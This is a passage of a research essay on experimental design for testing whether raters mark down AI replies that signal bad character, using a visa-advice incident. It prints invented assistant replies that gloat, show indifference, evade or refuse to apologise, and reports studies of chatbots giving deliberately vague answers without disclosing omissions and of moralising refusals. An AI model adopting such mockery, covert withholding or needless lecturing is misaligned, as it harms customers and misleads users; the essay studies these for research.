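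This suggests that people take a machine's apparent state of mind seriously, which they must do for a vice penalty to exist. But knowledge is not a vice, and the study did not vary what Jarvis wanted. On average, participants disagreed that he wanted to pollute the water, whatever kind of agent he was. The study therefore did not test how people react to attitudes, such as those revealed by a reply that gloats or threatens to do the same again.

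Oddly, when people fell ill, participants in Stuart and Kneer's study blamed the robot less than they blamed the human or the company, and also less than they blamed a robot whose pollution had hurt nobody. The second difference was barely significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and not significant when it did not (p = 0.078), so it needs replicating. Stuart and Kneer suspect that serious harm makes people look for a responsible human. They worry that a system trained on such blame could learn to prefer riskier actions.

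The same tendency would distort the harm equivalent. If raters blamed the booking company for a larger loss, the neutral reply's rating might barely fall, or might even rise.

The other study, *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023), reports three experiments with 1,153 participants in total. It appeared in April 2023, so its participants had probably not yet used ChatGPT. When an AI system's decision seemed more harmful or less fair, people put more blame on its developers and users, but little or no more on the system. Blame is different from a low rating, however, because a rater may mark a reply down for a bad outcome while thinking the company is at fault.

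One of these experiments came close to testing a character signal. The AI system explained its decision, and in some versions the explanation was plainly discriminatory, for example because it relied on race or gender. Such an explanation would reveal prejudice in a human decision-maker. When participants read it, they blamed the developers and users more, but did not blame the AI more. A discriminatory reason also makes the decision itself more unfair, so the versions differed in the wrong done as well as in the character signal. Still, people can evidently see something bad in an output and attribute it to the humans behind the system. In the travel case, a rater might give the amused reply a 2 because the company let its assistant talk to customers like that. Her low mark would count towards the total cue effect but not the vice penalty, because she has not attributed a vice to the assistant.

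The best predictor of blame for the AI was whether people thought blaming a machine made sense. People who thought it did blamed the AI as much as they blamed anyone else, and those who thought it didn't assigned the AI no blame. The evidence for this comes from participants' written reasons, because Lima and colleagues tried and failed to change how autonomous the systems seemed. If raters of AI outputs divide in the same way, the average vice penalty might not match any rater's penalty. For example, if half the raters deducted two points for apparent callousness and the other half deducted none, the average would be one point.

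The wider research on blame also does not support the idea that people consistently blame machines less than humans. Manoli and colleagues review some studies in which people blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers for accidents, and others in which people were less outraged by discrimination when an AI, rather than a human, was responsible.

### Wanting to punish a machine

People want to punish AI systems, but most doubt that it would do much good. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2021) asked 3,315 Americans about harm in medicine or war caused by an AI program, a robot or a human. On a four-point scale starting at 0, their wish to punish averaged 1.42 for the AI and robots and 2.41 for the humans. They rated the machines as barely aware of what they were doing (0.54, against 1.92 for the humans). The weaker wish to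 punish machines fits the punishment game described earlier, in which men spent less to punish a low transfer when a computer had made it.

Participants who read about a machine also rated whether punishing it would achieve various aims, on a five-point scale where negative numbers mean disagreement. They disagreed that punishment would achieve retribution (−0.89) or deter the machine from future offences (−0.75), but they agreed that a machine could learn from what it had done wrong (0.55). Low ratings in training are meant to teach a system what it did wrong, so raters who want a better system have a good reason to give them.

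In Lima and colleagues' study, people's wish to punish a machine was unrelated to their belief that it could reform (r = −0.02). It rose with their belief that punishment would deter (r = 0.34) and that it would achieve retribution (r = 0.28). People therefore probably did not mainly want to correct the machine. This weakly suggests a retributive motive, but the link with deterrence was at least as strong, and people's accounts of their own motives are unreliable. The study also did not vary the machines' character. The machines had done serious harm, and punishing them is a much stronger reaction than giving a chatbot's reply a low rating.

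### Refusals that people rated

These studies all had people judge machines from descriptions. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead had people rate replies that a language model had written. Each of the 480 American participants used four chatbots, one each for offensive language, dangerous topics, false information and privacy. They made two innocent-sounding requests to each chatbot, such as one for classic jokes, and imagined a harmless purpose for one request and a malicious purpose for the other. Each participant rated all eight replies, for a total of 3,840 evaluations.

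GPT-4o had written five kinds of reply to each request in advance. *Full compliance* answered the request completely. A *direct refusal* declined without elaborating, while an *explanation-based refusal* gave a reason. *Redirection* declined but offered related information. *Partial compliance* looked cooperative but was deliberately vague or incomplete, without disclosing that anything was withheld.

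Every participant saw four full answers and one reply of each other kind. Half of the participants saw the full answers given to requests with harmless purposes, and the other half saw them given to requests with malicious ones. The researchers also rotated the kinds of refusal across topics. Participants rated each reply on several seven-point scales immediately after reading it. The first row of the table gives the baseline rating, and the other rows give the difference from it.

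| Reply | Helpfulness | Ethical appropriateness | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.38 | 5.96 | 5.52 | 5.35 | 2.30 |
| Partial compliance | −1.42 | −0.62 | −1.41 | −0.94 | +1.11 |
| Redirection | −2.79 | −1.71 | −2.74 | −1.77 | +2.27 |
| Explanation-based refusal | −3.08 | −1.45 | −2.68 | −1.10 | +2.31 |
| Direct refusal | −3.68 | −2.36 | −3.45 | −2.63 | +2.85 |

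These are large differences on a seven-point scale. The kind of reply accounted for about 22% of the variation in ratings of ethical appropriateness, while the user's purpose accounted for almost none. Zheng and colleagues note that they could not check whether participants stayed in role, so the malicious purposes may not have felt very real.

People preferred partial compliance, a reply that looks like an answer but deliberately gives little information, to every open refusal. This counts against the prediction that evasiveness lowers ratings, because such a reply is evasive in the ordinary sense of the word. People even rated it slightly more transparent than a refusal that gave reasons. That difference is small and could be chance, but if people had recognised the reply as evasive, they should have rated it much less transparent than the refusal.

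The most likely explanation is that participants did not notice that something was missing from the vague replies. The omission is not obvious from a vague reply alone, and participants never saw the full answer to the same request. A reader who took the vagueness for a slightly thin answer would have seen no sign of the AI's character.

The difference in ratings may also be due to helpfulness, which the study did not hold equal. A vague reply about classic jokes still gives the reader something about classic jokes, which a direct refusal does not. Participants judged that the vague replies complied with the request far more than the direct refusals did (1.34 points below full compliance, compared with 4.18). People may have disliked the vagueness but still rated these replies higher because they got something out of them. The study was designed to find out which refusals users will put up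 with, and it answers that question well. Testing how evasiveness itself affects ratings would require giving readers of both versions the same information.

The direct and explanation-based refusals are closer to matched outputs, because both withheld everything the user had asked for. Adding a reason raised ratings of ethical appropriateness by 0.91 points and satisfaction by 0.77. The direct refusal may have made the system seem curt or indifferent. But the reason also gave people information and made the reply longer, so this difference can't be attributed to character either.

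Zheng and colleagues then scored the same five kinds of reply with five reward models and with GPT-4o as a judge, using their own requests and 440 others that looked harmful. Most of the models changed their scores sharply when the request came with a malicious purpose. For the innocent-sounding requests, the higher scores shifted from full and partial compliance to direct and explanation-based refusals. The paper also reports that partial compliance was often the lowest-scoring refusal whatever the purpose, which is hard to reconcile with that shift. Several models gave their top score in malicious contexts to the direct refusal, the reply that people liked least. For the harmful-looking requests, rankings varied between models, and two models scored full compliance highest even when the purpose was malicious.

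An experimenter therefore cannot measure a vice penalty in either people or an existing reward model and assume that the other has the same one.

Vague replies may also be rarer in practice than this study might suggest. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to 16 recent models and classified the 3,200 results. The models complied fully or partly 21% of the time. When they refused, they usually did so explicitly, and most models tended to give ethical reasons, which put the fault on the user, rather than cite a company rule or a lack of ability. Raters who see refusals from these models will therefore get a lecture more often than a vague reply. Li and colleagues worry that such refusals could shame or provoke users. A lecturing refusal, like defiance, sets the system against the user, but the system is objecting to what the user did rather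 than defending its own actions.

### Tone in existing preference data

If raters penalized bad character heavily, the replies they reject should sound nastier than the ones they choose. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) looked for such differences in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of about 169,000 pairs of replies that Anthropic released in 2022, and found only very small ones. Chosen replies were slightly more joyful and loving, and rejected ones slightly angrier. Being chosen had a correlation of about 0.017 with positive sentiment, which accounts for roughly 0.03% of the variation, and about −0.007 with markers of politeness.

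This does not show that raters ignore tone. Each entry in the dataset contains the whole conversation, and the two entries in a pair differ only in the last reply. The entries in the analysis averaged about 950 characters, which suggests that the tone scores also covered the shared text. If so, the scores would hide most of the difference between the two final replies.

Replies that gloat over someone's loss are also presumably rare in this data, and a rare feature can strongly affect the ratings of the replies that have it without noticeably changing a correlation across thousands of pairs. There is some sign of this in the toxicity scores, which measure abusive or offensive language. Nearly all the replies scored close to zero, but extreme scores were more common among rejected replies. Adding the toxicity score to a reward model made it better at telling chosen replies from rejected ones,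 with an increase from 0.74 to 0.80 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The tone categories also match character poorly. Software that sorts text into joy, love and anger might well classify the travel assistant's amused remark as joy. A polite brush-off could score well on politeness markers and still seem callous. To measure the effect of tone, an experimenter has to vary it while keeping the content the same.

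### What to expect from each signal

The evidence supports some rough predictions, although most of it concerns blame for described acts rather than ratings of replies. For all four signals, raters' reactions will probably depend on whether they think a machine can be blamed at all.

*Defiance* seems the cue most likely to lower ratings. A reply insisting that the system would give the same visa advice again expresses knowledge and intention, and people in the Jarvis study ascribed knowledge to a robot about as readily as to a human. People can react to defiance without believing that the system feels anything. But a defiant reply also indicates what the system will do next, so much of the total cue effect could come from expected harm. The vice penalty, whether large or small, will therefore be unusually hard to isolate.

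*Glee* has better support from the research on human wrongdoers, but it depends more on feelings that people doubt a chatbot has. The total cue effect should be clear, since a joke at a stranded customer's expense is rude whether a person or a chatbot makes it, but the vice penalty should be smaller than for a human. An experimenter could test this by showing two groups the same amused reply and telling one group that a human employee wrote it.

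*Callousness* may produce the smallest vice penalty if the reply is merely cold. People who compare ChatGPT's feelings to a rock's already assume that it does not care about them, so they learn nothing new from a cold reply. Open contempt, such as telling the customer that $400 is nothing to complain about, should have a larger effect. But a cold reply could still stand out if raters are used to warm-sounding chatbots, because people infer more about character from unusual behaviour.

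For *evasiveness*, even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Raters who miss the evasion may prefer the reply to a blunt refusal, as participants did with partial compliance. Those who notice it will probably suspect that the system is hiding something, and rate the reply lower largely because of the suspected harm. The manipulation check therefore matters most for this signal. Without it, an experimenter who found no effect could not tell whether raters tolerated the evasion or didn't notice it.

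## Writing outputs that differ only in character

The study of refusals was hard to interpret because it mixed content with manner. An experimenter can avoid this by preparing the materials in a fixed order. She first specifies the harm in a document that every rater reads. She then places the character signal at a point after the harm is complete, and writes the versions of the reply last. The materials below are invented examples, and nobody has tested them on raters.

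### The incident record

The *incident record* is a short account of what happened, identical for every rater. For the travel case it could be:

> On 3 March a customer asked the travel assistant on a booking site whether she needed a visa. The assistant wrongly told her that she did not, because one entry in the company's visa data was out of date. On 10 March the airline refused to let her board and told her why. On 11 March the company's engineers corrected the entry, checked all other bookings to that country and found that nobody else had received the wrong answer. On 12 March the customer, who had a copy of the 3 March chat, wrote to the assistant to ask how to claim a refund and whether it accepted that its advice had been wrong. She read the reply and sent in her claim the same day. Under its usual rules, the airline refunded $120 of her $520 fare, so she lost $400.

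Most of these details are there to stop raters from guessing missing facts differently in different versions. For example, raters might suspect that a nasty reply put a customer off claiming her refund, and they would then see a larger loss in the nasty versions. The record therefore includes her claim and its result.

The record will not make raters' beliefs exactly the same across versions. Even on the details that Dafoe and colleagues spelled out, readers' beliefs almost always still differed somewhat between versions. Adding detail also makes scenarios longer, which tires readers and can make the scenarios implausible. Some details can even create a new difference between versions. If raters learned that staff approve every reply before the assistant sends it, a gloating reply would make them think worse of the staff.

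Dafoe and his co-authors had more success when they built a chance event into the story. An officer shot the president of a fragile democracy, and either the president died and the army took power, or the president recovered and democracy survived. Because luck had decided the type of government, readers had less reason to infer anything else from it. That method doesn't suit character signals, because if raters were told that a lottery had picked the assistant's tone, the tone would reveal nothing about the assistant's character.

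### A signal that comes too late to cause the harm

The record dates the missed flight two days before the reply, so that raters can see which came first. In *Benefiting From Misfortune*, Inbar, Pizarro and Cushman (2012) used a similar design to study judgments of a person who could not have caused the harm. In their first experiment, 97 participants read about a money manager who made money on bonds that paid out either only if an earthquake struck a certain poor country or only if none did. The researchers chose an earthquake rather than a financial crisis because participants might have believed that financial bets can cause a financial crisis. On a nine-point scale, participants blamed him more when he profited from the earthquake (4.33 against 2.35).

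The earthquake happened in only one of the two stories, so the harm was not equal. A second experiment, with 200 participants, varied the bet and the outcome separately. An investor bet that a company's shares would rise or fall, and the shares then rose or fell. Participants blamed him more for betting on a fall than on a rise (3.68 against 2.55), and the outcome made no difference.

The difference in blame remained when the researchers controlled for whether participants thought the man was good or bad overall. They attribute it to a more specific inference, that he now wanted something bad to happen. An experimenter studying AI ratings should therefore ask raters about particular traits and attitudes, since a general question about whether the assistant seems good or bad might not capture what they are reacting to.

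Second, Inbar and colleagues checked whether participants had understood what caused the outcome. In a third experiment they asked how much control the manager had over it, because people sometimes half-believe that wishing for something helps to bring it about. Raters are unlikely to think that the assistant's amusement kept a customer off a plane two days earlier, but one extra question would check this.

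### Five versions of the reply

Each reply below has 60 words in five sentences. The first three sentences explain how to claim the refund and are the same in every reply. Italics mark the one sentence that differs from the neutral version.

| Version | Full text of the reply | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | You can ask for a refund under My Trips. Select the booking, choose Refund and attach the notice that the airline gave you. Claims close on 31 March. On 3 March I told you that you did not need a visa, but you did. This message is a reply to the complaint you sent about your flight on 10 March. | Nothing. This is the baseline. |
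| Callous | You can ask for a refund under My Trips. Select the booking, choose Refund and attach the notice that the airline gave you. Claims close on 31 March. On 3 March I told you that you did not need a visa, but you did. *What happened to you does not matter to me, and I see no reason it should.* | Indifference to the customer replaces the closing formula. |
| Gleeful | You can ask for a refund under My Trips. Select the booking, choose Refund and attach the notice that the airline gave you. Claims close on 31 March. On 3 March I told you that you did not need a visa, but you did. *I admit that I enjoyed hearing how your trip ended, and it still makes me laugh.* | Pleasure at her bad luck replaces the closing formula. |
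| Evasive | You can ask for a refund under My Trips. Select the booking, choose Refund and attach the notice that the airline gave you. Claims close on 31 March. *Visa rules can be complicated, and an airline may turn a traveller away for many reasons.* This message is a reply to the complaint you sent about your flight on 10 March. | A true but irrelevant remark replaces the admission. |
| Defiant | You can ask for a refund under My Trips. Select the booking, choose Refund and attach the notice that the airline gave you. Claims close on 31 March. On 3 March I told you that you did not need a visa, but you did. *I am not going to apologise for that answer, whatever you or anybody else may think.* | A refusal to apologise replaces the closing formula. |

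The neutral version ends with a dull sentence so that the other versions can replace it with one of equal length. If that sentence were useful, such as one giving a phone number, the neutral reply would be more helpful than the others. The neutral version also leaves out any apology. If it included one, comparing it with the defiant version would mix a penalty for defiance with credit for remorse, as in the revenge experiments.

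The callous remark expresses indifference to the customer but does not comment on the size of her loss, because a rater who read that $400 was trivial might come to agree. The gleeful remark mentions the end of her trip only in general terms. A joke about her standing at the gate with her bags would sound more natural, but it would make her distress more vivid, which could raise the perceived harm. Neither remark mentions how helpless she was. *The Cognition of Severe Moral Failure* reports that people see evil largely in how an aggressor treats someone weak or dependent, so mocking her helplessness would add a second signal of evil.

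These are single examples of each signal. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) points out that researchers can randomly assign whole texts but not the hidden features inside them, and that a text can express the same feature in many ways. If raters dislike the gleeful reply, they may be reacting to the glee or to this particular sentence. To tell which, the experimenter needs several wordings of each signal across several scenarios.

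### Why some signals are harder to match

*Evasiveness* normally means withholding information, so the record gives raters all the facts before they see the reply. The customer has them too, because the airline told her why she could not board and she has kept the old chat. The evasive reply therefore avoids a direct question without depriving anyone of information. None of the studies of evasive companies separated the two.

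The two replies are still not perfectly matched. The customer asked for an acknowledgement, and the reply that withholds it may hurt her a little. Raters may also reward the neutral reply for owning up, which could explain part of the difference between the two ratings.

Defiance can sound like a promise to do it again, so the defiant reply refuses to apologise but does not threaten to repeat the answer. Such a threat would also be false, because engineers have corrected the data. It matters that engineers made the correction, because Wheat and Goodwin found that people who judged an act evil had less faith that the offender could reform. If raters read instead that the assistant had "learned from its mistake", they might believe this of the neutral assistant but not the defiant one. A corrected database entry does not depend on the assistant's attitude. The correction still leaves open what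 else a defiant system might do, which needs separate treatment.

*Glee* and *callousness* are easy to write without changing the facts, but they can hurt the customer who reads them. To remove that harm, the experimenter can run a variant in which the customer always receives the neutral reply and the remark appears in a private note. Raters read that the assistant adds a note to an internal log after each complaint, and that the customer never sees it. The three notes, each 16 words long, could be:

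- Neutral: "This note belongs to the complaint that she sent us about her flight on 10 March."
- Callous: "What happened to her does not matter to me, and I see no reason it should."
- Gleeful: "I admit that I enjoyed hearing how her trip ended, and it still makes me laugh."

The gleeful note resembles the stories about onlookers in *Pleasure From Another's Pain*. If the note lowers ratings about as much as the gleeful reply did, the customer's hurt feelings can't explain much of the penalty.

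A smaller drop would be harder to interpret, because raters may also think that a private joke is less bad than an open insult, or that it is not really part of the output. The private note could instead make the effect larger, since a system that is polite to customers and mocks them in private looks two-faced. Pairing the note with the neutral reply limits this problem because that reply contains no show of concern.

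### Two controls

Raters may mark down the callous reply because they object to callousness, or because it is less kind than they expect a chatbot to be. A *warm version* helps separate these reasons. It matches the neutral reply except for the last sentence, which becomes "I am very sorry, and I can see how upsetting it was to miss your trip."

Suppose the warm reply averages 5.6 and the callous reply 3.5 (invented figures). If the neutral reply averages 3.7, nearly all of the gap comes from removing the warmth. If it averages 5.0, most of the gap comes from adding the callous remark. The warm sentence contains both an apology and sympathy, so comparing the warm and neutral replies can't show which of the two affects ratings.

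Raters may also give a gleeful reply a low score because it is strange. Booking sites do not normally tell customers that their misfortune is funny, so a rater might think the system has malfunctioned. To measure this effect, the *odd version* ends with a sentence that is true and harmless but out of place: "The word visa has four letters, and so do the words gate, seat, wing and moon." If the odd reply scores 4.2 and the neutral reply 5.0, strangeness alone may account for about 0.8 points of the penalty for glee.

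That calculation only works if the odd reply seems about as strange as the gleeful one and doesn't suggest bad character. The second condition might not hold, since someone who has just lost $400 might take wordplay for mockery. The pilot has to test both conditions.

### Rewriting with a language model

An experimenter can write one set of replies by hand, but may want a language model to do the rewriting in a study with dozens of scenarios. Collecting real replies that sound callous and comparing their ratings with those of other replies would be even quicker, but *The Confounder Trap* (2026) explains that this measures the effect of documents that have a feature, not the effect of the feature itself. Callous replies may also be shorter or less useful, which could lower their ratings. The paper says one way to separate these effects is to write or select texts so that the feature is unrelated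 to anything else about them.

Language models can't be relied on to change only one thing. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports that three models editing 86 student essays changed the meaning even when told to correct only the grammar. One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars do not outweigh the cons, and a model "corrected" this to say that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits. Across the various kinds of edit, the models also roughly doubled both positive and negative emotional language. In matched replies, that could make the neutral version warm or cold.

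Models also tend to make claims sound more certain. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers, and between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrases changed how certain the claim sounded. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. Instructions to preserve certainty helped but did not solve the problem. The evasive reply is particularly at risk because it depends on phrases such as "can be complicated" and "may turn a traveller away". A model that makes these phrases more certain removes the evasiveness it was supposed to keep.

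Choosing a larger model does not reliably solve this problem. In the same study, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters distorted certainty more often on average than a Qwen model with 8 billion (49.4% versus 37.5%). Both studies mostly used small or inexpensive models, so the experimenter should test the model she plans to use.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, propose a way to cancel out unwanted changes. They developed it to find out which features of a text a reward model responds to. Let y be the original neutral reply, Re(y, 1) a model's callous rewrite of it, and R the score that a reply receives. The obvious estimate of the effect of callousness compares the rewrite with the original:

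R(Re(y, 1)) − R(y)

If the model tidied the grammar while adding callousness, this difference includes the effect of tidier grammar. The researchers therefore have the model rewrite the callous version back into a neutral one, and compare the two rewrites:

R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

Both replies have now been through the model, so both have tidy grammar, and the grammar drops out of the comparison.

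To test the method, Reber and colleagues used a feature that should not matter to a reward model: whether a film review begins with a vowel. They added typing errors only to reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o change the openings. GPT-4o also corrected the errors without being asked. One review scored −7.6 with its errors, −5.6 after the first rewrite and −5.6 after the second. When the researchers compared originals with rewrites, an opening vowel seemed to lower scores, and the apparent effect grew as they added more errors. The effect stayed close to zero, however many errors they added, when they compared rewrites with other rewrites. In a second test, of how length affects a sentiment classifier, comparing originals with rewrites worked nearly as well, so the error is not always large.

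The proof that the method works rests on two assumptions. The first is that the unwanted changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. *RewardExplainer* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. When an AI judge scored the quality of simple rewrites out of 10, those that added a feature averaged 9.38 and those that removed one averaged 7.97. With a second judge, the averages were 9.44 and 8.43. If removing callousness leaves a trace of it behind, the "neutral" rewrite will sound slightly cold and the experiment will underestimate the effect. A more careful procedure in the same paper, called evidence-guided rewriting, almost closed the gap (9.60 against 9.32 with the first judge).

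It is also a problem that the callous reply has been through the model twice and the neutral one only once. Belem and colleagues found that shifts in certainty built up over repeated paraphrases of medical sentences, but in scientific ones most of the change came in the first round. The experimenter could give both replies two passes by having the model paraphrase the neutral reply as well.

The second assumption is that the unwanted changes affect the score by the same amount whether or not the feature is present. This seems less likely to hold for people than for reward models. People may see a typing error in a callous reply as further evidence that the assistant doesn't care, but see the same error in a neutral reply as only a mistake.

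Even if both assumptions hold, the errors cancel only on average. Reber and colleagues rewrote 25,000 film reviews twice for about $60, and an average over that many texts is informative. An experiment with people might have only 20 scenarios, so one bad rewrite can affect the result.

Other methods let the text vary and correct for the differences afterwards. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) changes a model's internal representations to push its text towards one feature, though it describes the result as "rarely surgical". It adjusts for the unwanted changes using embeddings, lists of numbers that summarise a text. But a good embedding also reveals which version the text is, so a simple adjustment would remove the effect the researcher wants to measure. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) describes a related approach by Imai and Nakamura,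 in which a generative model produces the texts and its internal representations help estimate the effect. These methods suit large collections of varied texts, but preventing the differences is simpler for short replies that share most of their sentences.

The experimenter should probably use a language model only to suggest wordings for the one sentence that changes, then paste that sentence into the fixed text so that the rest of the reply never goes through the model. However she uses the model, two people who do not know the hypothesis should check every set against a list of its facts, such as the date, the deadline and the refund steps. They should also compare the versions in pairs, unlabelled and in random order, and note which one sounds more certain or more helpful about the refund. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) recommends keeping every prompt,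 model version and setting so that other researchers can see where a wording came from.

### The pilot

Writers can misjudge how a reply comes across, so the experimenter needs to pilot the outputs with people similar to the main study's raters, but not the same people. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends expert review, ratings by users, manipulation checks and a pretest in the target population for any model-generated materials. An AI judge can help find weak wordings early, but it can't replace the pilot raters. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) advises against using a model's ratings of experimental materials unless researchers have validated the procedure against human judgements.

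Each pilot rater reads the incident record and one version of the reply, then answers the questions below, mostly on seven-point scales. The thresholds are suggestions and do not come from published research. The experimenter should set her own before she collects data.

| Question | Requirement |
|---|---|
| How callous, gleeful, evasive, defiant, warm and strange does the assistant seem? | The intended trait is at least 1.5 points higher than in the neutral version, and rises more than any other trait. |
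| How much money did the customer lose? | At least 90% of the raters of each version answer $400. |
| How bad was the outcome for the customer? | Within half a point of the neutral version. |
| How accurate are the statements in the reply? | Within half a point of the neutral version. |
| How clear is it what the customer should do next? | Within half a point of the neutral version. |
| How believable is it that a booking site's assistant would write this? | An average of at least 3 for each version. |

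Asking raters how callous an assistant is may suggest to them that it is callous, so the list of traits they rate should include some good ones and be in random order. Bad traits will inevitably overlap, since anyone who laughs at a stranded customer will also seem callous. Under the first rule, ratings of other traits may therefore change, as long as the rating of the intended trait rises most.

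The evasive reply needs an extra check because raters can easily miss the evasion. Researchers should ask pilot raters whether the assistant answered the customer's question about its advice, and at least 80% should say it did not. For the hidden notes, researchers should similarly ask whether the customer saw them. The odd version should be about as strange as the gleeful one and no more callous or gleeful than the neutral one.

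The experimenter should also check a few beliefs that the signal should not change. Dafoe and colleagues call these checks placebo tests. They recommend choosing beliefs that the wording could plausibly shift and that could affect the answer, but that concern something the factor under study could not have altered. In their own survey, they asked what the country had been like ten years earlier. In the travel case, the experimenter could ask about matters settled before 12 March, such as how easily the customer could have checked the visa rules herself. If raters of the gleeful version think this would have been harder, the remark has changed their view of the incident as well as of the assistant.

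For the questions that require equal answers, a strict rule is that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference between versions must lie within half a point of zero. Finding no significant difference is not enough, because a small pilot can easily miss a real one. If answers have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about 155 raters per version are needed for an 80% chance of passing a question on which the versions do not differ. An experimenter who cannot recruit that many could accept a wider margin, but would have to acknowledge that the versions might have differed more in how harmful they seemed.

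When one version fails, the experimenter can rewrite its changed sentence and test it once more with new raters. If it fails again on harm, accuracy or clarity, she should discard the whole set for that scenario, because with unlimited retries some version would eventually pass by luck. If the neutral version fails, for instance because raters find it cold, she has to discard the set at once, since every comparison uses that version.

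The pilot should not ask for an overall rating of the reply. If it did, the experimenter would know which sets produced the largest drops in rating and would be tempted to keep those, and the main study would then exaggerate the vice penalty.

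## Ruling out other reasons for a low rating

Suppose the gleeful reply passes every check in the pilot, and raters in the main study give it 3.5 on average, against 5.0 for the neutral reply. One sentence has lowered the average rating by 1.5 points, but the averages do not show why. Raters may have marked down a system that seems to enjoy a customer's bad luck, which would be a vice penalty. They may also have misremembered her loss as larger, expected such a system to do more harm, counted the insult as an injury to her, found the reply less useful, or hoped that a low rating would train the system to be more polite. Matching the outputs cannot separate these reasons, because the same sentence can produce all of them.

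Researchers who study punishment have a similar problem. Carlsmith and colleagues point out that American courts now punish mostly with time in jail, so the length of a sentence does not reveal the motive behind it. They looked for facts that matter under one theory of punishment but not the other. Someone who punishes to deter crime should be harsher when the crime is hard to detect, because a thief who is rarely caught has less to fear, and when the case gets a lot of publicity. Someone who punishes because offenders deserve it should ignore both facts and care about how serious the wrong was. In their first study, the 336 participants responded strongly to the seriousness of the offence, but not to how likely it was to be detected or how often such offences happened.

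An experimenter can use the same method on ratings by *crossing* a second factor with the character signal. She shows both replies under two sets of circumstances, such as an assistant still in use and one that the company has retired, and compares the gap between the replies:

change in gap = (neutral − gleeful, in use) − (neutral − gleeful, retired)

If the gap between the two replies' ratings is 1.5 points for the assistant in use and 0.9 for the retired one (invented figures), then 0.6 points of the gap depend on the assistant still being in use. She compares gaps rather than single ratings because retirement might raise or lower the ratings of both replies for reasons unrelated to character.

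| Rival explanation | Circumstances to compare | Gap if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Raters misremember the harm as greater. | Raters record the harm before reading the reply, or after rating it. | Smaller when they record it first |
| Raters expect more harm from such a system. | The assistant is still in use, or the company has retired it. | Smaller for the retired assistant |
| Raters count the insult to the customer. | The customer received the reply, or a mail fault stopped it. | Smaller when she never saw it |
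| Raters think the reply less useful. | The customer needed the refund steps, or already had her refund. | Smaller when she already had it |
| Raters want to teach the system manners. | Developers train on the rating, or the researchers discard it. | Smaller when they discard it |

A gap that stays the same counts against the explanation in that row, provided the study is large enough to detect a change and raters understood the circumstances.

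### Remembering the harm as worse

The incident record gives the loss as $400, and the pilot checks that raters remember the figure. A rater who remembers it can still come to see the loss as more serious after reading the amused remark. To prevent this, the experimenter can have half of the raters write down the loss and score its seriousness before they see the reply. The early question may make those raters take the loss more seriously, but that should affect the ratings of both replies.

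Raters can also exaggerate the assistant's part in causing the harm, as readers did with the speeding driver who was hiding cocaine. They might forget the out-of-date entry in the visa data and blame the missed flight on an assistant that doesn't care.

The experimenter can test this by making somebody else responsible for the error. In this variant, a clerk on the company's phone line gave the wrong visa advice and the assistant only answered the complaint, so the fourth sentence of each reply begins "On 3 March our phone line told you". If the gleeful remark lowers ratings as much as before, exaggerated blame for the flight cannot explain the gap. The variant also makes the assistant an onlooker, like those in *Pleasure From Another's Pain*.

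### Expecting more harm

The retired assistant is the most important of these comparisons, and the easiest to get wrong. If the record shows that the company shut the assistant down on 13 March but gives no reason, raters will come up with one. Those who read the gleeful reply may assume that the company shut it down for mocking customers. They might take that as proof of its bad character, or feel that it has already been punished and doesn't need a low rating from them.

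In Dafoe and colleagues' model, survey respondents fill in missing facts like this by drawing on their rough knowledge of which things go together in the real world. The researchers surveyed 3,080 Americans about an imaginary country. When the scenario gave few other details, calling the country a democracy changed the answers to every background question, even the one about oil reserves. By the same logic, a rater who reads the gleeful remark will assume whatever she thinks goes with a gloating chatbot, such as careless testing or a company that ignores complaints.

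Stating the missing facts solves only part of the problem, as one of Dafoe and colleagues' replications shows. In the original study, DeSante investigated why Americans were less willing to support welfare for an applicant with a typically Black name than for one with a typically white name. He wanted to separate racial animus from beliefs about work ethic, much as a study of ratings has to separate dislike of a vice from beliefs about future harm. His scenarios therefore included an assessment of each applicant as a worker. In the replication, this assessment reduced the differences in what people assumed about the applicants' work experience and criminal convictions. But people still made different assumptions about whether the applicants had grown up poor and whether they would soon have another child.

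Extra facts can also widen a difference that already exists. Dafoe and colleagues warn that placing the imaginary country in the Middle East would widen the difference in what people assume about its religion. In the travel case, adding that the company had trained its assistant to be courteous could make raters find the gleeful remark more revealing, because the assistant made it despite the training.

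A deeper problem with reassuring raters about the system's conduct is that it also reassures them about its character. Krasnow and colleagues found that once people knew how a wrongdoer treated them personally, they based their punishment on that. An experimenter might therefore let raters first book a trip with the assistant and find it accurate and polite. That would probably calm their fears, but it would also make the assistant seem less callous, so the gap in ratings would shrink whether fear or perceived callousness had caused it. Retirement works better because it prevents future harm without being evidence of good character.

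To stop raters from guessing why the company retired the assistant, the experimenter can present the decision as random, even though a lottery didn't work for choosing the assistant's tone. The record could say that the company had been running two assistants, could afford to keep only one, and tossed a coin on 13 March. Raters would then read either that the company kept using the assistant or that the company deleted it.

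The record also needs to state the odds. Dafoe and colleagues describe a survey in which a lottery decided whether an employee got a subsidised childcare place. Winners and losers still held different beliefs about the firm, perhaps because winners assumed that it offered many places and losers assumed that it offered few. A coin toss between two assistants leaves less room for such guesses.

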